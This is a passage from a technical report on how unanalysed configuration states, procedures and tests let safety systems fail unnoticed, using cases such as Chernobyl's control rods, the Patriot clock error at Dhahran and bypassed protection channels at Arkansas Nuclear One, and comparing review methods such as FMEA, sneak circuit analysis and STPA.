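In January 2008 the NRC sent a generic letter, a formal request to the whole industry, about gas in emergency cooling systems. It had counted more than 60 cases of gas in these systems since May 1997, when hydrogen ruined two high-pressure injection pumps at Oconee-3 in South Carolina. The remaining pump would also have been ruined if the operators had started it. At Quad Cities in 2003, a crew vented a pipe for 12 minutes before any water came out. At Duane Arnold, heat from a feedwater pipe had been boiling the water in an adjoining injection pipe since the plant first started up, as fast as staff could vent the steam.

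These events had many causes, including leaking valves and poor designs, so the figure of 60 is not a count of faulty procedures. But the letter describes several problems that would hide a faulty procedure. Some plants required staff to check for gas downstream of the pumps but not in the suction pipes, where gas may do more harm. Some drawings showed sloping pipes as level, which put the vents in the wrong places. Some operators had come to expect large amounts of gas and did not record them as a problem. The NRC asked every operator to review its systems and report within nine months, but judged that the plants could run safely in the meantime.

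### Chernobyl: control rods that first added reactivity

At Palo Verde, emergency cooling might have failed. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the emergency shutdown probably made the accident worse.

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type with a very large graphite core, 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. It had 211 control and safety rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. An emergency shutdown, or *scram*, drives them into the core. The rods had a flaw that Soviet experts left out of their first account to other countries in 1986. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, revised the international verdict on the accident largely because of it. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

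#### What happened when a rod moved

Each rod travels in a channel filled with water, and water absorbs some neutrons too. If water simply replaced a rod as it rose, raising the rod would have less effect. The designers therefore hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorbing part of most rods. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. But the displacer was shorter than the core, so a scram from the fully raised position went like this:

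1. At the start, the absorber is above the core. The displacer, about 4.5 metres long, hangs in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.
2. The rod starts to move down at about 0.4 metres per second. At the top of the core, absorber replaces water, and the reaction there slows.
3. At the bottom of the core, graphite pushes the water out of the channel, and the reaction there speeds up.
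4. After about three seconds, the graphite reaches the bottom and has no more water to push out. The absorber continues down, but the full journey takes 18 seconds.

Whether the gain at the bottom outweighs the loss at the top depends on where the reactor is producing its power. An RBMK core is so large that distant parts affect each other only weakly. Just before the accident, the upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors, so absorber entering at the top did little to slow the chain reaction at the bottom.

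The result also depends on how many rods start from the fully raised position. A rod already a metre into the core has only about 25 centimetres of water left under its graphite. RBMK crews had a measure for this, the *operating reactivity margin*, which expresses the absorption provided by the rods in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. A low margin means most rods are at or near the top.

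The 1991 report of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, reprinted by the IAEA, gives results from later research on how the margin changes the effect of a scram. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction is growing or shrinking. At a reactivity of +β, the chain reaction grows too fast for any mechanical system to control.

| Margin when the scram begins | Effect on reactivity |
|---|---|
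| about 30 rods | strong reduction |
| about 15 rods | reduction of less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | **increase** during the first eight seconds |

#### What the crew knew about the margin

The operating rules required the crew to get the chief engineer's permission to continue if the margin fell below 26 rods, and to shut the reactor down if it fell below 15. Soviet authorities had added these limits after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. But nobody had told staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere that the margin determined whether a scram would work. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they understood the limits as a way to keep enough rods available to spread the power evenly through the core.

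The margin was also hard to find out. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements. The design had no alarm or automatic shutdown for a low margin.

On 25 April 1986, the crew began reducing power to test whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps after a loss of outside electricity. This was part of the plant's emergency design, and the plant should have tested it before Unit 4 entered service in 1983. In the first six hours, the reactivity margin fell from the equivalent of 31 control rods to 13.2, already below the limit. In the afternoon, the grid controller in Kiev asked for a delay, so the reactor stayed at half power until late evening. Xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators had to withdraw rods to compensate.

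Soon after midnight on 26 April, the reactor's power at Chernobyl fell to 30 megawatts. The crew raised it to 200 and went ahead with the test, which called for 700. A calculation made at another plant after the accident, using data from the magnetic tape, put the operating reactivity margin at that point at about 8 rods. The IAEA thinks the operator probably did not know the margin. At 01:23:40, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds after that, another alarm pointed to a ruptured fuel channel. The control rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

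#### Who or what was to blame

The crew broke the 15-rod rule, so this was partly a departure from procedure in the sense used earlier. The IAEA still criticises them for that, and more severely for changing the test on the spot. But the rule was a poor safeguard even when obeyed, because a scram at 15 rods was weak and the rule did not specify where the individual rods should be.

The IAEA is also cautious about what destroyed the reactor, calling the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", which seems about right. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps it was powering, and more of the cooling water turned to steam. In that core, more steam increased reactivity, and this alone may have started the rise in power.

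Before the accident, the crew had blocked an automatic shutdown that would have acted when the turbines stopped, as normal procedures required at such low power. That shutdown would have driven in the same rods from the same positions, and might have destroyed the reactor a little sooner. The IAEA's first report, in 1986, said that the shutdown would have saved the reactor, but the 1992 report withdrew the claim.

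#### The warning from Ignalina

Physicists had already measured the rod effect. In late 1983, staff starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that reactivity rose when rods began to move down from the top. The same thing happened during the start-up of Chernobyl-4. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the accident, has an English translation of a letter reporting the Ignalina results. The increase was at most 0.01β for a manual control rod, and 0.03β when the 24 emergency rods went down.

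These small numbers came from start-up measurements on a new reactor. At Chernobyl in 1986, by contrast, nearly all the rods were near the top of a core with a badly distorted power distribution. The scientific institute responsible for the RBMK had warned that a scram might add reactivity in a reactor at half power with a reduced margin and an uneven power distribution. It also said that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

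Three proposals followed: to redesign the rods to remove the lower column of water, to analyse accidents using the measured behaviour of the rods, and meanwhile to limit how many rods could be fully raised. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said design changes would come, but did not make them. He also recommended that crews fully raise no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The plants never adopted the recommendation. Shteynberg's commission points out that the limit would still have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, so it might not have been enough.

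The IAEA attributes the inaction to an apparently widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur. They then occurred in almost every detail. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced that the rods would in future rest 1.2 metres inside the core and that the minimum margin would be 30 rods. The first change only required staff to readjust the switches that set the rods' upper limit.

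### Dhahran: a clock error that grew with running time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery was protecting the air base there but did not engage the missile. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

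The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. They expected it to move often to avoid detection, and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, it had to protect fixed sites against much faster missiles, so crews generally set up the batteries in permanent positions and left them on. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

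When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes signals only from the *range gate*, a small area around that point. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and continues tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the target.

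#### From a rounding error to a miss

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. This means multiplying by 0.1, which a binary computer cannot store exactly. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100..., and the pattern goes on forever, as 0.333... does in decimal. The computer's registers held 24 bits. If one of them was for the sign, 23 were left, and cutting the number off there gives

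838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046...

This is too small by about 0.000000095 seconds, and the error recurs with every tick of the clock. In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s.

At 2,000 metres per second, a missile travels about 687 metres in that time. The results match GAO's figures:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
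|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion. Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Data from Israel implied that this happened after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for five times as long.

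GAO does not explain why the timing error did not cancel out. If the computer had subtracted two times containing the same error, almost all of it would have cancelled, so the program must have compared a time containing this error with a more accurate one.

#### The warning from Israel

As at Chernobyl, there had been a warning. Israeli crews recorded data from their Patriots, but American commanders did not, because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But they assumed that other crews were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time, and they did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking.

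On 21 February, the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Officials thought more detail was unnecessary because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A crew that knew the 20-hour figure could have avoided the problem by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. With the gate correctly placed, the battery would have had a target to fire at, though it might still have missed.

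### Conditions with no control position

In all three cases, the safety function depended on something that ordinary operation changed, and no control's position showed the change. An operator at Palo Verde could have checked both valves on the sump pipe and found them correctly shut, but nothing would have indicated that the pipe between them was dry. At Dhahran, no switch was in the wrong position. Chernobyl is the closest to an exception because every rod had a position, but the crew could not work out the reactivity margin by looking at about 200 rod positions.

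The earlier definition of configuration state is too narrow here, because whether a safety function works can also depend on the air in a pipe, the power distribution in a core or the hours since a restart. People at each of the three sites or at a sister installation had already noticed the problem. But the crews at Palo Verde and Dhahran had no limit to check, and the crew at Chernobyl had a limit but did not know what it protected.

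## Why design reviews overlook configuration states

At Palo Verde, the pump calculations assumed a full pipe, while the procedure that emptied it was in a different set of documents.

American rules define a plant's *design basis* as the functions its equipment must perform and the limits its designers chose. Reviewers check that the equipment can perform those functions within those limits during a list of postulated accidents. They usually assume that valves and switches are in the positions the design specifies. They consider how crews run, test and repair the plant only if someone has made it a design assumption.

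### Failure modes and effects analysis

Reviewers often rely on *failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, which works through a system one part at a time:

1. List the parts.
2. For each part, list the ways it can fail. A valve, for instance, can stick open, stick shut or leak.
3. Assume that one of these failures has happened and trace its effect on the neighbouring parts, the train and the safety function.
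4. Record how the crew would notice, and what would still do the job.

For one train of a simple two-train cooling system, part of the result might look like this:

| Part | Assumed failure | Effect on this train | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | does not start | no flow | the other train |
| Breaker | does not close | pump has no power | the other train |
| Suction valve | sticks shut | pump gets no water | the other train |
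| Start relay | sends no signal | no automatic start | the other train, or a start by hand |

In every line of the table, something still works after the failure, so the design meets the *single-failure criterion*, the rule that no single failure may defeat the safety function. But at Oskarshamn-2 in 1996, both pump breakers were open, although neither had failed. The closest line in the table covers only one breaker, which has failed. In terms of the earlier model, the analyst varies *H* one part at a time and leaves *c* fixed.

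Design reviews don't analyze every configuration state because there are too many. A system with 200 parts and three failure modes each needs 600 lines of analysis. If it also has 20 switches and valves with two positions each, it has 2²⁰, or about a million, configuration states, and repeating the analysis for all of them would take over 600 million lines. Most of those states will never occur, so a sensible analyst would try only the ones that crews actually produce. The method allows this, but the list of parts doesn't show which states those are.

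Software failures are hard even to list. Program logic fails when some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers an existing fault, not because it wears out. For NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002*, staff compared eleven sets of failure modes for digital safety systems and merged them into one set, but concluded that a particular system might have other failure modes. They also examined six ways of applying the method to software and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them.

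### The bypassed channel at Arkansas Nuclear One

Reviewers can repeat the analysis with equipment out of service and still get the wrong answer, as happened at Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor.

The plant measures each important quantity, such as containment pressure, through four separate channels. A safety system starts when any two channels send a start signal. If one channel is faulty, the crew can either bypass it or put it in the *tripped* state. After a bypass, two of the remaining three channels must send the signal. A tripped channel counts as sending the signal permanently, so the system starts when one more channel sends it.

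When the plant was first licensed, its owner wanted permission to leave one channel bypassed indefinitely. The NRC refused because it feared that one fault might affect several channels. It later allowed a 48-hour bypass, judging such a fault unlikely in so short a time, and offered longer bypasses to plants that could show their channels were independent. The operating company, Entergy, applied in 1993. On 3 April 1995 the NRC agreed that a faulty channel could stay bypassed until the next cold shutdown.

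*Issuance of Amendment No. 159 to Facility Operating License No. DPR-51* (Kalman, 1995) reports that Entergy assumed in its updated FMEA that one of the four channels was bypassed, and concluded that no single failure in the other three would stop the protection system from performing its function.

The mistake was about electrical power. Each channel had its own supply, called a vital bus, but the four buses depended on only two batteries. Kalman mentions the two batteries and still judges the buses adequately independent. The tests had concentrated on whether a fault on one bus could spread to another. Engineers had applied surges of up to 1,500 volts to a mock-up and analysed the loss of bus B with channel A bypassed. But a plant can also lose two buses at once if their common source fails, even when no fault spreads between them.

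According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-81* (1997), if the crew had bypassed a channel and both outside power and the direct-current supply in the other half of the plant had failed, both channels in that half would have lost power. The protection logic registers a loss of power as a falling reading. The unpowered channels would therefore signal a safety system to start if it starts on a *low* reading, but never if it starts on a *high* reading, as with containment pressure.

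The number of channels still able to report a high reading is therefore:

| | Both power divisions working | One division dead |
|---|---|---|
| All four channels in service | 4 | 2 |
| One channel bypassed | 3 | **1**, if the bypassed channel is in the working division |

With only one of the two needed, the plant would not automatically seal the containment or start the containment spray or emergency feedwater (this plant's name for auxiliary feedwater).

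An analysis with all four channels in service would rightly have passed the design, because two live channels are enough. In that state, an error about how a dead channel behaves would not have affected the required functions. The error became dangerous only in combination with a bypass, which the NRC had just allowed to last for months.

The plant discovered the problem on 30 October 1996, nearly 19 months after the approval. It went back to the 48-hour limit and planned to change the hardware by 1999. Entergy reasoned that the system would still perform its design function if a bypass lasted no longer than 48 hours. This is wrong as a description of the circuit, since the functions would be just as unavailable in the first hour as later. It makes sense only as a judgement about probability, because the other failures have about one-180th as much time to occur during a 48-hour bypass as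 during a year-long one.

#### Tripping the channel instead

Putting a faulty channel in the tripped state makes the safety system more likely to act. This sounds safer, but some actions do harm if they come too early. In 1997, Waterford-3 and Arkansas Unit 2 both found a problem with the channels that measure the level in the refuelling water tank. If one channel was tripped, as the rules allowed, and another failed during a leak, the emergency pumps could have switched from the tank to the containment sump too soon.

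In two more of the NRC's cases, at Crystal River-3 and Three Mile Island Unit 1, the operators might have been unable to apply a bypass they needed. If one direct-current supply failed during a large leak, they could not override the start signal for the other train. That train would start, which is what a reviewer normally checks. But at Three Mile Island the crew would then have to reduce the flow so that the pumps had enough inlet pressure after switching to the sump, and the designers had not allowed for that step in this situation.

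The NRC blamed the original analyses and also the independent checks that should have caught their errors.

### Procedures that come after the design

Designers do most of their analysis before a plant runs, when many of the detailed procedures don't exist. Operations and maintenance staff write those later and revise them for decades. A revision may be a single line, such as Palo Verde's instruction to drain a pipe, and whoever approves it has to recognise that it affects a calculation other people made many years before.

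The process industries have a similar problem with automatic shutdown systems, which engineers design from a safety requirements specification. In *What was Said, What was not Said* (2025), Jahanian points out that a requirement missing from this specification will not get into the design, and that testing will not catch the omission because testers check the system against the same document.

The main international standard does not assign anyone to write the specification. The owner knows how people will run the plant and the supplier knows the technology, so each may reasonably expect the other to supply a missing detail. Jahanian recommends writing the specification in stages, with responsibility passing gradually from owner to supplier. In the example schedule, the bypass requirements are among the last to be settled, after engineers have designed the hardware in detail and verified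 that the system meets its reliability target. This order is realistic because some details cannot be known earlier, but a late decision about bypasses may conflict with hardware the supplier has already designed.

Jahanian also notes that specifications mostly list what a system must do and seldom what it must not do. At Buncefield, a rule that the high-level switch must not have any position that disables it would have ruled out the lever's lowered position. Jahanian argues from professional experience and gives no figures, but the argument is convincing for configuration states, because many of them should never occur, yet nobody thought to forbid them.

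#### A procedure that exposed a design error

On 19 July 1995, a few months after the bypass approval, staff at Arkansas Unit 2 were trying out emergency procedures on the plant's simulator. They simulated the loss of one direct-current supply and unexpectedly lost both trains of emergency feedwater. NRC's *Review of Preliminary Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (1996) traces the loss of feedwater to a 1984 modification.

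The designers fitted certain feedwater valves with a relay that signaled them to close if direct current failed. They assumed that the alternating current, which drives the valves, would fail at the same time, so the valves would stay open. In the simulation, however, the main generator stayed connected and kept supplying alternating current for about 30 seconds as it ran down. The valves closed in that time, and nobody could reopen them until power returned.

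In the real plant, the voltage might have lasted only about ten seconds, leaving the valves partly open. The NRC assumed the worse result in its preliminary analysis. It multiplied the yearly chance of losing that supply, about 3.9 in 10,000, by a one-in-ten chance that the crew would fail to restore the feedwater, and got a yearly chance of core damage of about 4 in 100,000.

The error remained for 11 years before people checking a procedure found it. A simulator run tests the assumptions of different analyses together, which separate reviews of each system may never do. *Summary report of events related to design deficiency* (Stručić, 2017) recommends using simulators in this way, with combinations of events, maintenance and single failures.

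### How many problems reviews miss

The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) gives the fullest American count of design-basis issues. A design-basis issue means, roughly, that a plant was seriously degraded, outside its design basis, or in a condition that its analyses or procedures did not cover. In 1997 the country's 110 operating reactors submitted 1,975 event reports, and 563 of them involved such an issue. Both figures count a report once for each reactor affected.

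Plants often gave several causes for the same issue. Original design errors contributed to 70 per cent, deficient procedures to 28 per cent and human error to 23 per cent. The reports also indicate how people found the problems:

| How the issue came to light | Reports |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 206 |
| By chance, through routine work or an operating problem | 119 |
| Review of the design basis | 113 |
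| Follow-up to an NRC notice or letter | 70 |
| NRC staff found it | 41 |
| Follow-up to an industry initiative | 14 |

Of the issues for which the report gave a method of discovery, a third were found by chance, slightly more than were found by the reviews meant to catch them.

These figures do not measure how common bad configuration states are, because the study deliberately excluded temporary conditions caused by operator error, including mispositioned controls and improper procedural requirements. The count therefore omits much of this report's subject. The 28 per cent for procedures does not measure it either, since it covers procedures that contributed to a lasting design problem.

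The total number of issues reported also depends heavily on how hard people looked for them. It rose from 194 in 1995 to 563 in 1997, as the NRC stepped up its design inspections. Twenty reactors reported no issues in 1997, and 13 of those had received less than the median number of engineering inspection hours. Most of the issues were minor. The NRC ranked 449 of them by risk and considered 22 per cent of those potentially significant.

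Stručić's study for the European Commission examined 774 selected events from four databases. The dominant problem was "unanalysed conditions", usually because designers had failed to identify what could start or worsen an accident, or how safety systems could fail during one. In the international database, design problems most often came to light through an event with actual consequences, and this became more common over time. In the American, French and German databases, a much larger share of design problems was found through reviews, maintenance and similar work. Evidently, reviews can find these problems, at least where plants do enough of them.

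### Sneak circuit analysis

Engineers have developed methods for finding failures that can occur when no part is broken. In *sneak circuit analysis*, the analyst assumes that every component works and looks for hidden paths that could start an unwanted function or block a wanted one. This is a direct search for cases in the second term of the failure model, where *H* is true but *c* is outside *S*. NASA used the method on the Redstone, Apollo, Skylab and Shuttle programmes.

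NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* (1995) describes how to do a sneak circuit analysis. The analyst collects wiring lists and circuit diagrams for the system as built and redraws them as network trees, which show how power reaches each load through the switches. The analyst then looks for five basic patterns in the trees. Each pattern has a list of clues, which are questions about what could go wrong in a circuit of that shape.

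The worst pattern resembles the letter H. A crossbar with switches and its own load connects two lines, each with its own power source. Some combinations of switch positions let current flow through the crossbar in an unintended direction. This pattern accounts for almost half of critical sneak circuits, and its clue list has more than 60 questions.

NASA lists four kinds of problem. Current can take a wrong path, a function can start or stop at an unexpected time, a display can be false or ambiguous, and a label can lead an operator to use the wrong control.

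Analysts found 44 sneak circuits on Skylab, the American space station, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993). This is good evidence that sneak circuit analysis finds problems, although the figure does not show how many sneak circuits remained or how many were dangerous. Savakoor, Bowles and Bonnell conclude in *Combining sneak circuit analysis and failure modes and effects analysis* that the two methods complement each other. This seems right, since failure modes and effects analysis looks for broken parts, while sneak circuit analysis assumes that every part works.

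Cost is a serious drawback. NASA advises using the method only where the hazard potential is high, and analysts cannot finish until the drawings are final, when changes are expensive. The method also applies mainly to circuits and software, so it would not have found the air at Palo Verde.

An analyst who finds a suspicious path needs to know the operating procedures to decide whether it is real. NASA instructs analysts to check the path against the latest drawings, the equipment and information about how people operate the system. An analyst who wrongly believes that crews never close two particular switches together may dismiss a genuine problem. *Identification of human errors of commission using Sneak Analysis* adapts the method to operator errors, using flow diagrams of questions about wrong actions that people might take, and applies it to a loss of coolant in a nuclear plant. The quality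 of the answers still depends on how well the person answering knows the control room.

### System-theoretic process analysis

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is broader because, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, it covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even when no component has failed. The analyst first lists the accidents to prevent and the constraints that would prevent them, then diagrams who or what controls each process, including the operators. For every control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe.

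The Westinghouse block on automatic safety injection, which operators used at North Anna and Trojan, would produce a list like this:

| How the action could be unsafe | The block on safety injection |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The crew cannot take control of the pumps to recirculate the water |
| Taken when it is dangerous | The crew blocks injection and then heats up the reactor, as at Trojan |
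| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew blocks injection before it has done its work |
| Kept up too long or stopped too soon | The block stays on in hot standby, as at North Anna |

Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each of these. An FMEA would probably contain none of the four lines, because the block works correctly in all of them.

The published comparisons favour STPA. Kim summarises a Japanese space agency trial on an unmanned spacecraft, in which STPA found everything an earlier type of analysis had found, as well as scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. *A system safety approach* (2019) reports that STPA identified more causes than FMEA for a radiotherapy system. Teikari, who reviewed methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, notes that in some systems STPA has found faults that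 traditional methods missed.

This evidence is encouraging but not very strong. A longer list of scenarios may include many that would never happen, and its length may partly reflect a more thorough analyst. A better test would give several teams a plant with a known hidden fault, such as the shared batteries at Arkansas, and see which methods led them to it. That case would be hard for STPA too, since listing "the crew bypasses a channel" as a control action does not show what two dead channels will do.

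STPA also depends on the diagram, which an analyst draws from design documents, written procedures and conversations with staff. Crews' unofficial practices will appear in it only if somebody mentions them. Practice can change after the analysis is finished, as it did with the local pump start at Turkey Point.

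## Why tests overlook configuration states

Testers have an advantage over design reviewers because they work on the real plant. A tester who tries to start a pump will discover an open breaker that a reviewer had assumed was closed, which is how the crew at Oskarshamn-2 found their open breakers. At Palo Verde, however, the quarterly valve test emptied the sump pipe and never revealed that it was dry.

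The most detailed study of faults that tests miss is the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022). It draws on an international database that then held about 1,800 common-cause failure events in reactors. The agency's *Summary of Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* reports that the ten countries that took part between 2019 and 2022 operate 282 reactors, about 63 per cent of the world's total.

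### How the study classified test failures

Analysts searched the database mainly for faults that had lasted longer than the interval between tests, and for faulty procedures that plants had corrected by changing their administrative controls or test policies. They also searched for records that mentioned tests, and the participating countries suggested further cases. This produced 71 events. Experts then went through them in two workshops and asked what had been wrong with the testing in each case. They dropped five events because the testing had been adequate, and seven more because the errors dated from the construction and commissioning of the plant. The remaining 59 fell into four categories:

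| What was wrong | Events | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the test | 16 | The test left out some operating modes, operating conditions or aspects of the system |
| Quality assurance | 33 | Nobody had made sure that the procedures for tests, maintenance and modifications were complete, adequate, valid and up to date |
| Performing the test | 9 | Staff had poor instructions, badly set instruments or too little training, or they skipped a step |
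| Verifying operability | 18 | Nobody confirmed that the equipment would work after a test, a repair or a modification |

The experts could not classify two events. With those two, the entries add up to 78, because one event can fall into several categories.

The analysts picked these events for their inadequate testing, so the shares do not apply to failures in general. Quality assurance was a problem in more than half of these events, but its share of all undetected faults could be different. The figure of 59 out of 1,800 is not a rate either, because the number depends on how the analysts searched. The database also covers only common-cause failures, so it would probably not include a single control-room switch in the wrong position, as at Turkey Point in 1997.

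Some of the 59 events have little to do with configuration states. In one, the coupling pins of two diesel generators wore out until neither generator could start. Still, the experts named procedures as the sole or main root cause of 34 events, compared with 18 for design and 5 for human actions.

### Modes, conditions and settings that tests left out

Of the 16 events in which the test did not cover enough, three concerned operating modes, two concerned operating conditions and eleven concerned some aspect of the system as a whole.

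The longest-lasting fault in the study went undetected for more than 24 years. During an audit, a plant found that a battery system did not have the capacity it needed while certain other systems were being tested at power. None of the plant's tests could have revealed this. In the earlier model, nothing in the battery was broken (*H* was true), but these operating modes were outside *S*.

Another plant changed the logic of the valves that seal its containment but overlooked one group of valves in the residual heat removal system. As a result, the plant could not have isolated the containment as required during shutdown. The Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that the plant should have tested the change during shutdown as well.

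Operating conditions are harder to test because a plant cannot safely create many of them. In one event, a motor-operated valve failed because its disc met more friction than the designers had expected. The plant's staff then realised they could not be sure its other valves would work in an emergency, when the pressure difference across them would be higher than in normal operation. Nobody can produce that pressure difference in a running plant just to test a valve, so the agency suggests laboratory tests. In the other event, a manufacturer's staff had used the wrong grease on some valves. The valves passed their regular tests, but the grease might have made them fail in the much higher temperatures of an accident.

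The system-level events include a fault that lasted 14 years at one site. Pumps often have a *leak-off* line, which returns some of the water so that the pump does not overheat when little is flowing to the plant. The site's maintenance procedure did not specify how to set the leak-off valves. They were set wrongly, so too much water returned through the leak-off line, and neither of two pumps could deliver its full design flow when the demand for cooling was high. Both pumps still ran, which was apparently enough to pass the routine tests. Staff found the problem only when they used a forced outage to run a full test with complete instrumentation. The plant then added the valve settings to its routine checks.

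### Why testing more often may not help

The agency concludes that none of the events happened because tests were too far apart. This matters because testing more often is a natural response to unreliable standby equipment, and it works well for many faults. A part that breaks at a random time between yearly tests stays broken for six months on average before a test reveals it. With monthly tests, the average is about two weeks.

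But this works only if the test can detect the fault. Over 14 years, a test that did not measure full flow would have passed those two pumps 56 times if run quarterly and more than 700 times if run weekly.

Testing more often does little to reduce the time that a safety function is disabled by errors made during tests. Suppose that staff leave a valve shut after one test in 200, and that the next test always reveals the error. The valve is then shut for one interval in 200, or 0.5 per cent of the time. If the plant switches from yearly to monthly tests, each error lasts one-twelfth as long but errors happen twelve times as often, so the valve is still shut for 0.5 per cent of the time.

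The agency's finding is weaker evidence than it appears, though. The analysts deliberately looked for faults that outlasted the test interval, which tends to exclude faults that a shorter interval would have caught sooner. The experts' form did not list the interval among the possible problems, although they could add problems of their own. The study also contradicts itself on one event, in which an adhesive coating kept a pilot valve from opening. Its entry for that event says the one-year test interval was too long to detect the problem in time.

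The individual cases are more convincing than the count of zero, because repeating the same test more often could not have revealed the undersized battery or the wrong leak-off settings.

### When the test line-up differs from the operating line-up

A *line-up* is the arrangement of valves, switches, power supplies and water sources for a particular task. Crews can rarely test a safety function in the line-up that an accident would require, because they would have to, for example, flood the containment sump or pump cold water into a hot reactor. So they test it in a substitute line-up, where some faults have no effect.

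At one site, staff fitted temporary filters to the suction lines of the auxiliary feedwater pumps before a cleaning operation. The procedure included a step for fitting the filters but none for removing them, so they stayed in place. This happened at three reactors. The pumps still passed their periodic tests because the tests used clean, demineralised water, which the filters did not noticeably affect. In an emergency, the plant might have had to switch to raw water, which would have clogged the filters.

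Sometimes the substitute is an artificial signal. Another plant replaced both level transmitters on a tank without updating the calibration procedure, so neither could measure the level correctly. The functional test only simulated draining the tank, so it checked how the electronics responded to a signal but not whether the signal matched the actual water level. Draining the tank would have revealed the error. In one of the commissioning cases that the experts set aside, two sensors in a containment sump had been mounted in the wrong position for more than 16 years, and the periodic test also only simulated draining.

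Power supplies can differ in the same way. After a modification, a plant had connected three level transmitters to the wrong power supply, when the design called for an uninterruptible one. The transmitters were on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor coolant. They would not have worked in an emergency, but they would have passed a test with normal power available.

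The measuring equipment can also be wrong. At one plant, the device for testing the safety valves on the steam generators had the wrong scaling factor. Staff used it to set the valves' opening pressure, which ended up too low, and any later check with the same device would have confirmed the setting. Staff discovered the error only when the plant bought a new device that used a different method. In another case, which lasted 13 years, the flow meters on three emergency feedwater pumps had openings that were too small, which restricted the flow. The meters also showed twice the real flow, so the pumps appeared to be delivering plenty of water.

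Simulated tests are often sensible because draining a tank takes time, produces waste water and may put the tank out of service. They become a problem when people treat a pass as proof that the whole safety function works and nobody checks the part the test left out in some other way.

### Preparations that hide the fault

Staff can also make a test useless by putting the equipment in good order first. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls this *preconditioning*. *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining Operability* (1998), a guide for NRC inspectors, defines it as altering, manipulating or adjusting the physical condition of equipment before a required test. The NRC expects plants to test equipment "as found", in the condition it has been in since the last test, because it would be in that condition if an accident happened.

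The guide's examples come from inspection reports. At one plant, the test procedures required technicians to inspect, clean and lubricate several circuit breakers before checking whether the breakers worked. At another, staff lubricated the stems of four containment spray valves and then measured how quickly the valves moved.

Another example was much harder to notice. One hand switch in the control room operated two valves, A and B, on certain heat exchangers. Both had to open in an accident, and a quarterly test measured how long each one took:

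1. With both valves closed, an operator turned the switch to open and timed valve A. Valve B opened too, but nobody timed it.
2. The operator closed both valves.
3. The operator turned the switch to open again and timed valve B.

Valve B had therefore always moved shortly before its test. If it had become stiff after three months of standing still, the first opening might have freed it, and the recorded time would have looked normal every quarter. This early movement was an unintended result of the order of the steps, and the plant could presumably have avoided it by timing both valves on the first opening.

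Work schedules can have the same effect. To shorten an outage, some plants serviced equipment and ran the surveillance test straight afterwards, so that one test served two purposes. Servicing the equipment first destroys any evidence that it would have failed the week before, so the test shows only that freshly serviced equipment works. The NRC warns that changing the order of apparently unrelated tests can also introduce preconditioning.

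The NRC allows some preparation before a test, mainly to protect people or equipment. One make of diesel generator tended to collect water in its cylinders, which could wreck the engine during a start, so the NRC let operators turn the engine over first to expel the water. They still had to start the engine a number of times each year without doing this.

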